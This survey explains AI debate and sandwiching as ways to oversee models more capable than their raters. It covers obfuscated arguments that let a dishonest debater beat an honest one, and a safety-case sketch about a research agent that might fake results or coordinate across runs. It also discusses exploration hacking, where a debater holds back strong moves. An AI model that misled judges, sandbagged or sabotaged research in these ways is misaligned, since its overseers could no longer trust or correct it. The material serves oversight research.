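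Even when a winning strategy exists, training may not find it. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier theory mostly analysed a game before a known judge and ignored how debaters learn. In their model, the debaters don't know how the judge decides and learn from one verdict per debate. They construct cases in which opposed debaters cannot learn to answer correctly, while debaters who cooperate to get the most out of the judge learn after a constant number of mistakes. These cases show that the PSPACE theorem alone is not a reason to expect debate training to succeed, though they are artificial and so don't show that it fails in practice.

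### The MNIST experiment

In 2018 language models could not hold a debate worth judging, so Irving and colleagues used images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole digit, but the judge saw only the four or six pixels they revealed. The judge was a small neural network already trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen non-blank pixels. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing a pixel. They could choose which pixels to show but could not misreport them. In one game, the dishonest debater tried to pass off a 5 as a 6 by revealing pixels along the bottom curve. The honest debater responded by revealing pixels at the top right, where most 6s are blank.

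| Pixels shown | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar can change its claim | Debate, liar commits in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate with commitment raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2% with four pixels and from 59.4% to 88.9% with six. Irving and colleagues explain the gain by supposing that an image usually contains more pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a lie. This would make six pixels, half of them chosen by an honest player, more useful to the judge than six random ones.

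Commitment accounts for much of the improvement. It made the liar name a digit at the start, so the honest player could choose pixels to rule that digit out. Without commitment, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit, so it could start by suggesting an 8 and finish by suggesting a 3. Commitment also made the judge's task easier, because the judge compared only the two digits the players had named instead of choosing among ten. To offset this, the researchers played out all nine possible lies for each image and counted the image as a loss if any of them worked. The version without commitment is probably the fairest comparison with random pixels, since the judge chooses among ten digits in both. Its gains of 11.5 and 15 points still show a clear advantage for honesty.

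A search program, rather than a trained model, played both debaters. It chose each pixel after trying 10,000 continuations, with full access to the judge. The experiment therefore tests whether honesty wins when both sides play very well, but not whether training would produce such players. Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, possibly because the players could reveal only non-blank pixels. An honest player therefore could not show the gap that proves a digit is not an 8.

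To test debate, the researchers needed debaters who were better at the task than the judge. They hid most of the image from the judge, so the debaters' advantage was knowing more rather than reasoning better. Later experiments reuse this design, for example by letting only the debaters read a text. The design is convenient because experimenters can control how much the judge sees. But success with hidden information is weaker evidence about debaters who reason better than the judge, because a judge can learn a missing fact from a single pixel but may not understand a difficult argument even after seeing more of it. This limitation may matter less if, as Lechner and colleagues expect, a superhuman system's advantage comes less from raw computation than from having learned facts about the world that people have not.

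Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a version with language. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge can't see. They can tell the judge anything they like, and each may reveal one pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully says that one spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims the photograph shows a dog, says the spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that if it were grass, there would be more green above or below it. Each lie commits Bob to further claims, until the dispute comes down to a single pixel that Alice can reveal. The honest player usually won, but these were informal games. The players had to limit how fast the judge could ask for information, because inventing a detailed lie takes time.

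### When the truth loses

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) turns the MNIST game into a mathematical model. In the model, the world consists of many separate facts, the debaters take turns revealing true ones, and the judge updates correctly on each fact but ignores that the debaters picked it strategically. If each debater can reveal N facts and the answer depends on no more than N, the honest debater wins because they can reveal everything relevant alone. With N + 1 relevant facts, the result can be as wrong as possible.

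They describe three ways this can happen:

- **Unfair questions.** Suppose a claim is true only if ten things all hold. The honest side has to show all ten, while its opponent only has to avoid mentioning them.
- **Unstable debates.** Sometimes the last fact can always reverse the answer, as when the question is whether an even or odd number of conditions hold. The judge may then side with whoever spoke last.
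- **Stalling.** A debater can raise an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution, and the opponent has to spend a turn on it. Alice's passport objection works like this. If the debate had ended before Bob could mention the expedited service, she would have won with it.

Kovařík and Carey suggest testing a debate by swapping the order of the speakers. If that makes a large difference, the debate is probably not tracking the truth well. The MNIST results fit this rule of thumb. In the four-pixel game without commitment, the honest player won 51.0% of the time when it went first and 68.4% when it went second. With commitment, the figures were 83.8% and 86.7%.

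Their model has no equivalent of Bob's claim about the blade of grass, because players can reveal facts but cannot make broader claims that later facts might contradict. Kovařík and Carey think such commitments are critical to debate's success, so their results may be too pessimistic about debates in ordinary language.

### Debate and amplification

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better. To compare the two, they split the job of H′, the model that imitates the person in amplification, between a Questioner, which asks the subquestions, and a Checker, which combines the answers.

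| Role | Amplification | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the answer | Answerer | One debater |
| Probes the answer | Questioner, which copies a person's subquestions | The other debater, which tries to win |
| Decides | Checker, which copies a person | Judge, or a model of the judge |
| Usual feedback | Examples to imitate at each step | One reward for the whole game |

Debate and amplification also correspond to two equivalent definitions of PSPACE: the class of problems that a two-player game can settle in a polynomial number of moves, and the class that a recursive procedure can solve at polynomial depth by repeatedly breaking problems into subproblems. In principle, then, the two methods can solve the same problems.

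Debate and amplification may need very different numbers of steps. Suppose there are 1,000 vacation destinations and the judge can compare only two at a time. Debate needs two statements. Alice names a place, and Bob wins if he can name a better one, so Alice has to start with the best. Amplification has to run something like a knockout tournament, which takes ten levels for 1,000 places and twenty for a million, and errors can compound at each level.

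Debate has this advantage over amplification because the opposing debater can search all the alternatives for the one that matters, whereas in amplification a person has to think of the right subquestion, or a model has to imitate a person thinking of it. Some useful subquestions may be too hard for any person to find. Irving and colleagues point out that amplification could gain the same advantage if the Questioner were trained as an opponent and rewarded for exposing inconsistencies in the Answerer's answers. Debaters could also learn partly from statements written by people, which would make debate more like amplification.

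Christiano and colleagues see the biggest difference between amplification and debate in who answers the subquestions. An independent copy of the model answers them in amplification, while in debate the answers come from one of the debaters, which has been trained to defend a particular answer to the main question. If the rater asks how fast a healthy baby breathes, the copy has no side to defend, but the debater is rewarded for winning, so the rater depends on the opponent to correct its answer. However, debate better protects a rater who might not think to ask about breathing.

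### Worries from 2018

Irving and colleagues list many ways that debate might fail. The first they discuss is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether you already believe its conclusion. A rater who thinks every cough needs medicine may side with whichever debater recommends it. The other debater's reply may also rely on a claim that both systems accept but the rater doesn't. Neither system has a reason to dispute the claim, so neither may ever explain it.

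Irving and colleagues suggest several remedies for poor judging. Developers could take a majority vote among judges, give more weight to people who reason well on independent tests, or train the judges. They could change the instructions, since people do better on science tests when the wording asks about knowledge instead of belief. They could also find out which kinds of question people judge badly and not trust debate on those. Irving and colleagues also take the PSPACE theorem to suggest that, above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' capacity limits what debate can do, but they leave open whether people are above that threshold.

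The last of these remedies, knowing where people judge badly, seems the most dependable. A majority vote doesn't help against a mistaken belief that most judges share. The threshold argument is also weaker than it sounds, because it assumes that H never makes a mistake. Lechner and colleagues studied judges who do. For any d greater than 1, they found problems on which the best learner makes at most d mistakes if every verdict is right, but every learner makes at least on the order of d × k mistakes if k verdicts are wrong. With d = 20, a judge who is wrong in 1% of debates could cause wrong answers on roughly 20% of questions, up to a constant factor. When a model learns from ordinary labels, its error rate can instead approach the rate of wrong labels. These are worst cases, but they suggest that debate could be unusually sensitive to a biased judge.

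Another worry is that the debate may involve concepts the judge has never encountered. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and Bob says that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They then narrow the disagreement to a single inference. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see whether a conclusion about functors follows from premises that both sides accept. Alice can't keep switching to other lemmas, because she has committed to this one as the first mistake.

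That works when the reasoning is mechanical, but Irving and colleagues admit that people constantly use concepts they can't formalise, and that questions that depend on these concepts are hard to debate. Many questions also require weighing several lines of evidence, while a debate follows only one. One debater can summarise the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary, but this is sure to work only if the pieces combine in a simple way, such as by addition. The rater's question partly requires this kind of weighing, since a doctor would consider the baby's breathing, feeding and age together.

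Debate is meant to make it clear when a question is too hard to settle, so the judge should reward a debater who says that the question can't be answered and successfully argues why. Developers would notice if debaters did this all the time. They would find it harder to notice when a debater confidently answers a question that nobody can settle and the opponent can't win by saying so.

A final worry is the title of one of the paper's subsections: "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" Irving and colleagues reply that the obvious fixes seem to make things worse. Rewarding both systems for honesty would first require a definition of honesty, and the two could agree on a consistent set of lies. In a zero-sum game, each has a reason to expose the other. Irving and colleagues add that ordinary reinforcement learning can also teach a system to fool whatever rewards it.

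This is a good argument for keeping the debaters opposed, but opposition only helps if the opponent can both spot the lie and make the judge see it. Training might also weaken that ability. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both systems become honest and lose the skill of refuting lies because they never need it, which leaves each vulnerable if the other starts lying again. Developers can sometimes prevent such cycles by having the current system also play against versions saved earlier in training, but this isn't guaranteed to work.

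## Obfuscated arguments: when the honest side cannot find the error

Debate protects the judge only if the honest debater can find the error in the dishonest one's argument. In 2019 and 2020, a team at OpenAI ran debates between people and found that a dishonest debater can often keep the honest one from doing so by offering an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that such an argument is wrong somewhere, but neither can find the faulty step.

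### Physics debates between people

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the first half-year of this work. They took questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need a firm grasp of concepts but little calculation. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. One person honestly defended the right answer and another defended a clearly worse one. The judge had at most ten minutes to read the debate and choose. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time, because they thought honesty should have an obvious advantage.

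Crowdworkers turned out to be careless judges, so the team screened them. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that they accepted people who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics problem wrong. The second condition ensured that the debated questions would be hard for the judges.

Free-form debates failed even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions or pretended not to understand them. The team therefore split debates into rounds. Each debater supported their answer with two to four claims, in 250 characters or fewer, and objected to the other's claims. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and the judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute.

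Such short claims were often ambiguous. One debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but water need not spill. If it means the ice and the trapped air together, water would spill if its displacement increased, but its displacement does not increase. The debater could switch between the two meanings, depending on which half of the argument the opponent attacked.

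The team's remedy was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater at that moment. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant and quote the answer to the judge. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so its answer can't be tailored to the dispute. If its answers are consistent, the opponent attacks the half of the argument that is false under that meaning, and if they aren't, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. Human debaters can't be copied, so when an answer surprised their opponent, they had to go back to the earlier round and replay the debate from there.

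In theory, cross-examination also extends debate between debaters of unlimited ability from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems with exponentially long solutions. The honest debater can ask about single details of a solution that is far too long to describe to the judge.

### One false step in a hundred

Cross-examination forces a dishonest debater to be clear, but a clear argument can still contain an error that the honest debater can't find. Suppose a dishonest debater's argument has 100 steps, exactly one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Each step looks 99% likely to be true. The honest debater knows for some other reason that the conclusion is wrong, but can challenge only one step. That challenge finds the false step 1% of the time, so the dishonest debater wins 99 debates out of 100. The honest debater would need about 69 debates to have an even chance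 of finding the false step at least once.

A stricter judge wouldn't solve this. If all 100 steps of an honest argument were true, a dishonest opponent could still say that each had a 1% chance of being wrong, and the judge would hear the same thing in both debates. A 1% doubt about each step is also compatible with almost any probability that the whole argument holds. That probability is 0% if exactly one step is false, 37% if the steps are independent (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and 99% if all the doubts have a single common cause.

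Barnes and Christiano describe a way to make such arguments. To defend a false claim F, a liar picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these two claims is false, but only someone who knows whether A is true can say which. The liar can split each claim again in a similar way. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, of which one is false, and each looks about 99.2% likely to be true.

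Something similar happened in a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes, who was playing both sides, believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used the Bernoulli principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe squirts further. The honest side was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

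As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. These examples are worrying, but they don't measure a failure rate. According to a reply below their post, they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

### The premise that fails

Irving and colleagues' 2018 theorem assumes debaters of unlimited ability. In their prime-counting debate, Bob could expose a false total because he knew the true count for every range. Suppose he can count exactly only in small ranges and has to estimate the rest. Alice claims eight primes too many and spreads the excess as evenly as she can each time she splits a range. After ten rounds there are 1,024 small ranges, and only about eight contain an error. If Bob has to guess which half to challenge each time, he ends up at a range with a correct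 count about 99% of the time.

In an example from cryptography, a dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes, is prime. The debater argues that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. A quick test can show that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. An honest debater who could reliably tell which half of the argument to challenge, in this round and every later one, could factor the number.

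Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular argument would fool a judge for long, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than running the test. In physics, though, the honest debater may distrust an argument only because, after years of solving problems, they find its approach messy, which is hard to convey to a layperson. A paediatrician who thinks the coughing baby looks well might have the same difficulty explaining that judgement.

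Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only what they could have checked themselves. In complexity terms, the class of problems debate can solve shrinks from PSPACE or NEXP to MA, roughly the problems whose solutions are short enough to write out and check quickly.

Iterated amplification has the same weakness, even when no one is dishonest. Suppose a person tries to find out whether RSA-2048 is prime by asking the model whether the number has a factor in each of a million ranges. For nearly every range, the model's best answer is "almost certainly not", so the person combines the answers and wrongly concludes that the number is prime. In general, a person may split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer, and they can't always tell such a split from a good one without working through the whole tree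 of subquestions.

### Writing the whole argument out

One way to rule out obfuscation is to allow only arguments that the debaters can check in full. In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, Alice writes out every step, Bob names one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. A liar with a 100-step argument would have to expand each step until a person could check it, and Bob could then check them all. A reader had already suggested much the same under the 2020 post, and the reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write down.

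Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for raters who disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because of a flaw in its method. She estimates that 75% of raters would agree about the flaw. If Bob objects, the question goes to raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

This requires that the final answer doesn't depend too finely on such estimates. If every rating probability shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by at most K × δ, for some number K. The right side then wins at least 60% of debates, and repeating the debate can raise that figure. The number of human judgements depends on K², not on the length of the argument, but it can still be very large. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol imply roughly 20 million judgements to settle one disputed step.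 A tighter proof could probably greatly reduce that number.

The debaters must also predict human judgements very accurately, and the theorem treats those judgements as the standard of truth. The paper leaves open what happens if people are wrong about some of the questions. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols for the same setting with a single prover and no opponent, but the prover would still depend on those judgements.

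### Making the liar find the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, take a different approach, which doesn't require anyone to write the whole argument out. Alice, the prover, has to find a mistake in the probabilities that Bob, the estimator, gives:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob says how likely "yes" is.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
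3. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. After the last round, human judgement settles the remaining subclaim.

Alice earns more points the further off Bob is, provided she names the right direction. She can also earn points if Bob's probabilities in one round are inconsistent with those he gave in the round before.

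In the 100-step example, Bob can say that exactly one step is false and that each has a 1% chance of being the false one. These figures are consistent, and they imply that the conclusion is wrong. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she will almost certainly pick a true step. Bob's estimate for that step is off by only one percentage point, so she gains almost nothing by picking it.

The theorem guarantees that an honest Alice earns at least a certain reward against any Bob if she can answer every subclaim and her argument meets a condition called stability. It also guarantees that, for any dishonest Alice, some Bob with comparable computing power can keep her average reward low, whether or not the argument is stable.

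"Comparable" depends heavily on the number of subclaims in each round, q, because Bob's work includes a factor of 2^(3q). That factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to split her argument into only a few subclaims per round. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Its method for constructing him needs the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to obtain, so training would have to find him some other way.

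Stability means that small errors about the subclaims cause only small errors about the conclusion. If Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most ε, the conclusion may be off by at most ρ × ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. Overturning the majority would require a quarter of the favourable studies to be wrong, so ρ is 4. For a chain of 100 steps that must all hold, ρ is 100. The cough question may be closer to the chain, since one danger sign, such as laboured breathing, can outweigh many reassuring ones.

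The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, that is about a thousand debates. If Alice repeatedly halves a chain of steps, the number of debates needed is about equal to the number of steps, which is no better than challenging steps at random. The protocol is therefore more promising for questions with a lot of overlapping evidence than for long proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate for the rest.

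If Alice has only unstable arguments for a true answer, she loses on average, so the protocol rejects some true answers to avoid accepting false ones. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by how an earlier version defined stability.

The logarithmic bound in *Debate is efficient with your time* keeps the judge's reading small, so none of these difficulties comes from how much the judge has to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that if the answer depends on the whole input, no judge can do much better than this bound, even by choosing at random what to read. But these results assume all-powerful debaters, and the paper lists limited debaters as an open problem. Reading a single step takes little effort, but it helps only if Bob knows which step to point to.

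### From winning debates to a safe system

Even if debate rewarded honesty perfectly, a developer would need to show more before relying on a system trained this way. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes what else is needed. A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system will be safe where it is used. This one covers an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

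Apart from a judge without large systematic errors, the case needs these premises:

| Premise | Support in the sketch |
|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can play the game well, and obfuscated arguments don't win | Proofs, which the developer would have to supply |
| Training finds such debaters | Theory for much simpler games |
| The debaters don't hold back good moves in training | Several ideas, but no established method |
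| Answers are stable | None: the evidence box is blank |
| The agent stays as accurate in use as in training | Continued debate training during use |
| The remaining errors can't add up to a disaster | The offline setting, regular resets and an analysis of possible attacks |

The last premise holds only if successful sabotage takes more bad actions than the agent is likely to take in a run. If the agent takes 1,000 actions and 1% are bad, it takes about ten bad actions, so sabotage must require clearly more than ten. Resets are meant to stop bad actions from accumulating across runs. Buhl and colleagues worry that the agent might coordinate across runs anyway, because every run uses the same underlying model.

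Prover-estimator debate also brings back the problem of ambiguity because it has no cross-examination. Alice could define a term one way in one subclaim and another way in the next. Buhl and colleagues hope that a later protocol will combine prover-estimator debate with cross-examination.

The sketch cites no experiments on stability, on models holding back good moves, or on continuing debate training during use. Most earlier debate experiments used a single set of reading questions and went only a few levels deep. Buhl and colleagues therefore list as open questions whether training reliably reaches the honest equilibrium and whether obfuscated arguments appear as predicted. They call their argument "not that strong with current techniques".

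They regard exploration hacking, in which a debater holds back good moves, as a major gap. A debater might never try certain strong counterarguments, so training can't reinforce them. A more accurate judge would not solve this, because the judge can't reward an argument that neither debater makes.

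## Sandwiching: testing oversight between non-experts and experts

Filling most of the gaps in the debate safety case requires experiments. But if the AI system in an experiment were more capable than any human, nobody could tell whether its supervisors had succeeded. Sandwiching avoids this problem by using a system that is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts.

### Cotra's proposal

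In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, urged researchers to practise on "narrowly superhuman" models. A model qualifies if it has the potential to beat some large group of people, such as workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, at one task, even if any specialist would do better. The task must also lack a simple automatic score, which rules out games such as Go.

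Researchers in a sandwiching project train a model twice. Experts first train it with demonstrations and feedback, which gives an idea of how well it can do under good supervision. Then people without the expertise try to train it to the same standard. Cotra gives three examples:

- Software engineers train a model to write short functions, and people who can't code try to match the result.
- Specialists train a model to give long answers to questions in economics or physics, and people who know very little about the subject try to match it.
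- People fluent in English and French train a translation model, and people who know only one of the languages try to match it, perhaps with a dictionary.

In the cough example, paediatricians would train one copy of the chatbot and untrained raters would train another. The paediatricians would then compare the two copies' replies.

The non-experts may not use any help from the experts until that final check. In a comment below the post, Cotra agreed that the experts and any data they produced must be "completely and totally absent" from the non-experts' training process. If a paediatrician wrote a list of questions for the rater to ask, a good result might only show that paediatricians can write useful lists, and nobody could write such a list for a problem that is beyond every expert.

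Bowman and colleagues also bar the raters from using anything experts have already written. Cotra was more lenient and suggested training models to find and summarise relevant papers for the raters. The stricter rule seems better for medicine, where a rater with a good textbook might not need the chatbot at all. Even under that rule, some expert knowledge gets in, because the chatbot learned from medical texts.

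The ban also answers an objection Cotra expected, that this is just product development under another name. A company that wanted better medical advice from its chatbot would hire paediatricians to rate it, which the ban rules out.

When Cotra wrote, no project had done all of this. OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts came closest. The trained model wrote better summaries than the Reddit users had, but the workers who rated the summaries could still judge them well enough, so the model never really surpassed its overseers.

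### Inner and outer loops

Bowman and colleagues turned the plan into a procedure:

1. The non-experts apply an oversight method to the model and keep adjusting what they do until they are convinced that the model performs well.
2. The experts examine the resulting model and compare it with one that they have carefully supervised themselves.
3. The researchers revise the oversight method, and the non-experts start again.

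In the inner loop, the non-experts repeat their attempts in step 1. The outer loop repeats all three steps and ends with a judgment on whether any version of the method is good enough for the task. If none is, the researchers also want to know how often the method fails and how much harm its failures would do.

The long-term goal is for the non-experts to succeed on their first attempt without feedback from the outer loop, because nobody could run an outer loop for a system more capable than every expert. AI developers do not seem to have reached this goal. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

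The experts' knowledge can also get back in through the outer loop. If researchers try many methods and keep the one whose results the experts like, the experts have in effect helped to choose it. Suppose a useless method has a 5% chance of passing the experts' check by luck. If researchers try 20 such methods, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who commented on a draft of Cotra's post, thought the experts' check was valuable "so long as we don't try too many times". Researchers could reduce this risk by testing the final version of a method only once, on a task that nobody used to develop it.

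In their own experiment, Bowman and colleagues relaxed the plan by having participants question a fixed model without training it, and by using an existing answer key in place of the experts. They argue that leaving out training matters little, because if people can reliably get good answers from a model, a developer can probably use those answers to train it. This is plausible unless the remaining errors are systematic, and an experiment without training would not show whether the model learns them.

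### Where amplification and debate fit in

Sandwiching is a way to test methods that non-experts could use to supervise a model, and Bowman and colleagues list several candidates. In the simplest, the rater questions the chatbot about the cough and looks for inconsistencies. They also list amplification, debate and market-making, a relative of debate in which a single model repeatedly produces the argument that would most change the judge's mind. Paediatricians would check the resulting replies whichever method was used, so researchers could compare the methods on the same scale.

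Bowman and colleagues think that debate and market-making suit sandwiching particularly well because both sometimes reward the model for misleading the judge. The non-experts would then have to resist being misled by a normally helpful model, which makes the test harder and more realistic.

Some earlier experiments had part of this structure. The physics debates at OpenAI had non-expert judges and an answer key, but the debaters were people, so there was no model whose ability fell between the non-experts' and the experts'. Wu and colleagues' work on summarising novels came closer, but at each step the model saw no more of the book than its overseers did.

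### Choosing a task

A follow-up to Cotra's post on LessWrong lists four things that a sandwiching project needs:

- a trustworthy way to measure success, such as expert ratings;
- a model that can do better than the people who will train it;
- room for improvement over simple methods such as ordinary human feedback;
- a plausible and fairly simple idea for achieving that improvement.

A model can do badly because it lacks ability or because its supervision is poor, so it is easy to misjudge how much better supervision would help. If a larger model does better under the same supervision, the smaller model's poor performance was partly due to lack of ability. The best test case would be a task on which larger models do no better until the supervision improves. In practice, the author was willing to accept tasks on which larger models do better, provided that better supervision would also help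 a lot at any given size.

The experts must also agree on what a good answer is. One commenter asked what would happen if most of the raters opposed abortion and most of the experts supported abortion rights. Matching the experts would then mean overriding the raters' values, which would be odd to call success. Another commenter replied that hardly anyone disputes the values that matter most for safety. That may be true, but disagreements like the one over abortion are still a good reason to choose medicine or translation over ethics for these experiments.

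Researchers can create the gap between the two groups of people in several ways:

| Source of the gap | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Less time | Non-experts have five minutes for a story that takes at least 15 to read | They could do the task unaided if they had longer |
| Hidden text | Non-experts see only short extracts from a long document | They lack facts, but may be able to follow all the reasoning |
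| Missing expertise | Non-experts have no medical training | The model must be good enough to compete with trained people |

Limiting non-experts' time or the text they can read is convenient because almost anyone can act as the expert once the limit is lifted. A lack of expertise is closer to the situation researchers worry about, because more time or text may not help.

The same follow-up post describes an example with hidden text. A model answers questions about a document that nearly fills its context (the amount of text it can take in at once), while each rater sees only about 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. One model picks the extract that best supports an answer, another checks whether it does, and a third learns to choose well-supported answers. The author gave this project five out of five for measurement but two for room for improvement, since simple methods might already do nearly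 as well. Extracts can also mislead out of context, as Ought's judges found with film reviews.

### Replacing the non-experts with a model

Sandwiching experiments with people are slow. A single question can take a participant tens of minutes, and setting up a study large enough to give a clear result usually takes weeks. Bowman therefore suggested artificial sandwiching, in which a weaker model replaces the non-expert, so that researchers could try a new method in a few hours. For example, a small model might judge a debate between two larger ones, or a model that can read only short texts might question one that has read a long document.

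Using a weaker model in place of human non-experts saves time, but researchers get no practice in working with people and don't learn how people and models misunderstand each other. The weaker model may also have much the same aims and habits as the stronger one, because developers trained both in similar ways. If the stronger model answers as well as it can, the weaker model does best by copying its answers. For example, if the weaker model alone is right 60% of the time and the stronger one 90%, an oversight method that gets the pair to 80% improves on the weaker model but does worse than copying. Researchers therefore need to compare any result with the accuracy of each model alone.

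Researchers have to make the strong model unreliable on purpose so that copying it is a bad strategy. Debate does this by assigning one side a wrong answer. One commenter suggested a chess experiment in which a weak program gets advice from a strong one that sometimes recommends a bad move. The bad moves could come from a third program trained to lose so subtly that only a strong player would notice. Researchers could then vary how often the bad moves occur and see when the advice stops being useful. However, faults that researchers introduce deliberately may be quite unlike those that arise in training.

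Another commenter worried that artificial sandwiching would leave out the most interesting part of the problem, how a person communicates what they want. A multiple-choice question already defines what counts as a good answer, but someone who asks for an essay or a website usually hasn't worked out every detail of what they want.

Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, studied a non-expert who wants a website and begins with a single sentence, such as a request for a recipe-sharing platform. The system splits the project into a tree of small decisions and asks the user to choose or rank options. The user can also answer "don't know" or "don't care". The system revises the tree after each group of questions, then writes a requirements document describing what the website should do. The score is the share of the user's hidden requirements that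 the document meets.

| Model | No questions to the user | Ordinary conversation | Tree of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The 54% improvement that Zhou and colleagues highlight is Gemini's rise from 0.359 to 0.554. Compared with asking the user nothing, the improvement was 19% for Gemini, 39% for GPT-5 and only 4% for Claude. Ordinary conversation made the documents worse for two of the three models, so how a system asks for guidance matters a great deal.

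Models also filled nearly every role in this comparison. Language models wrote the hidden requirements, based on real websites, while one model simulated the user and another did the scoring. Zhou and colleagues checked the simulated user against real ones, but the main results show how well models can draw out requirements that models wrote. They also trained their system on users' feedback, which restored the training step that Bowman and colleagues had left out.

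### From matching experts to overseeing systems beyond them

Suppose the untrained raters succeed and their chatbot gives advice as good as the one the paediatricians trained. To conclude that people could use the same method on a system beyond all experts, one has to assume that:

1. the experts were right about which answers were good;
2. the method did not depend on the experts' knowledge;
3. the method keeps working as the system becomes more capable;
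4. the system behaves the same way when nobody can check it;
5. the overseers can tell when the method has failed.

Cotra's main argument is that if a set of tools contains no expert knowledge, and it works in several fields and for people at several levels of ability, there is no particular reason for it to stop working when a model goes from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. This is reasonable for a small step, since nothing special need happen at the level of the best human, but it gives little support for using the tools on systems far ahead of everyone. The argument also needs evidence from several levels of ability, which a single sandwiching experiment can't provide.

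Some evidence suggests that oversight gets harder as the skill gap between the overseer and the overseen system grows. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Engels and colleagues (2025) measured oversight in four games: debate, the social deduction game Mafia, a search for backdoors in code, and war games. At the same skill gap, oversight worked best in debate, but success fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger. A method that works across the gap between a parent and a paediatrician may therefore fail across a larger one.

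Yudkowsky listed other conditions that might hold in an experiment but not afterwards. The model in the experiment may be too weak to understand human psychology in detail, so it can't exploit the raters' weaknesses. The researchers may have trained it only lightly against the raters' judgement. A much more capable system might also change the world enough that the situations it faces no longer resemble those in training. Yudkowsky wanted researchers to state such conditions when they report a success, but he didn't think the conditions made the experiments useless.

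Without experts, the raters could judge whether the method had failed only by their own confidence. Even an experiment that finds no failures can't rule out rare ones. If paediatricians read 300 replies and find none dangerous, the true rate of dangerous replies could still be about 1%, because at that rate 300 replies would all be safe about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

### Objections to the proposal

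One early commenter on Cotra's post feared that a model that had merely learned to please its raters would also look good to investors and engineers, so the worst projects might give the most impressive demonstrations. The commenter thought sandwiching was the most promising part of the post because it confronts this problem, but put an 80% probability on nobody solving the problem in a general way without major conceptual progress. Cotra replied that attempts to solve it could themselves lead to such progress, which is compatible with the commenter's estimate. The experts' check exposes answers that fool only the raters, but not those that also fool the experts.

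The same commenter compared the problem to that of a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows what the business needs but has to rely on a lawyer who doesn't know the business. An owner who was also a lawyer would usually get a better contract than the two of them together. People have had this problem for centuries without solving it, so the commenter saw little reason to expect raters and chatbots to do better.

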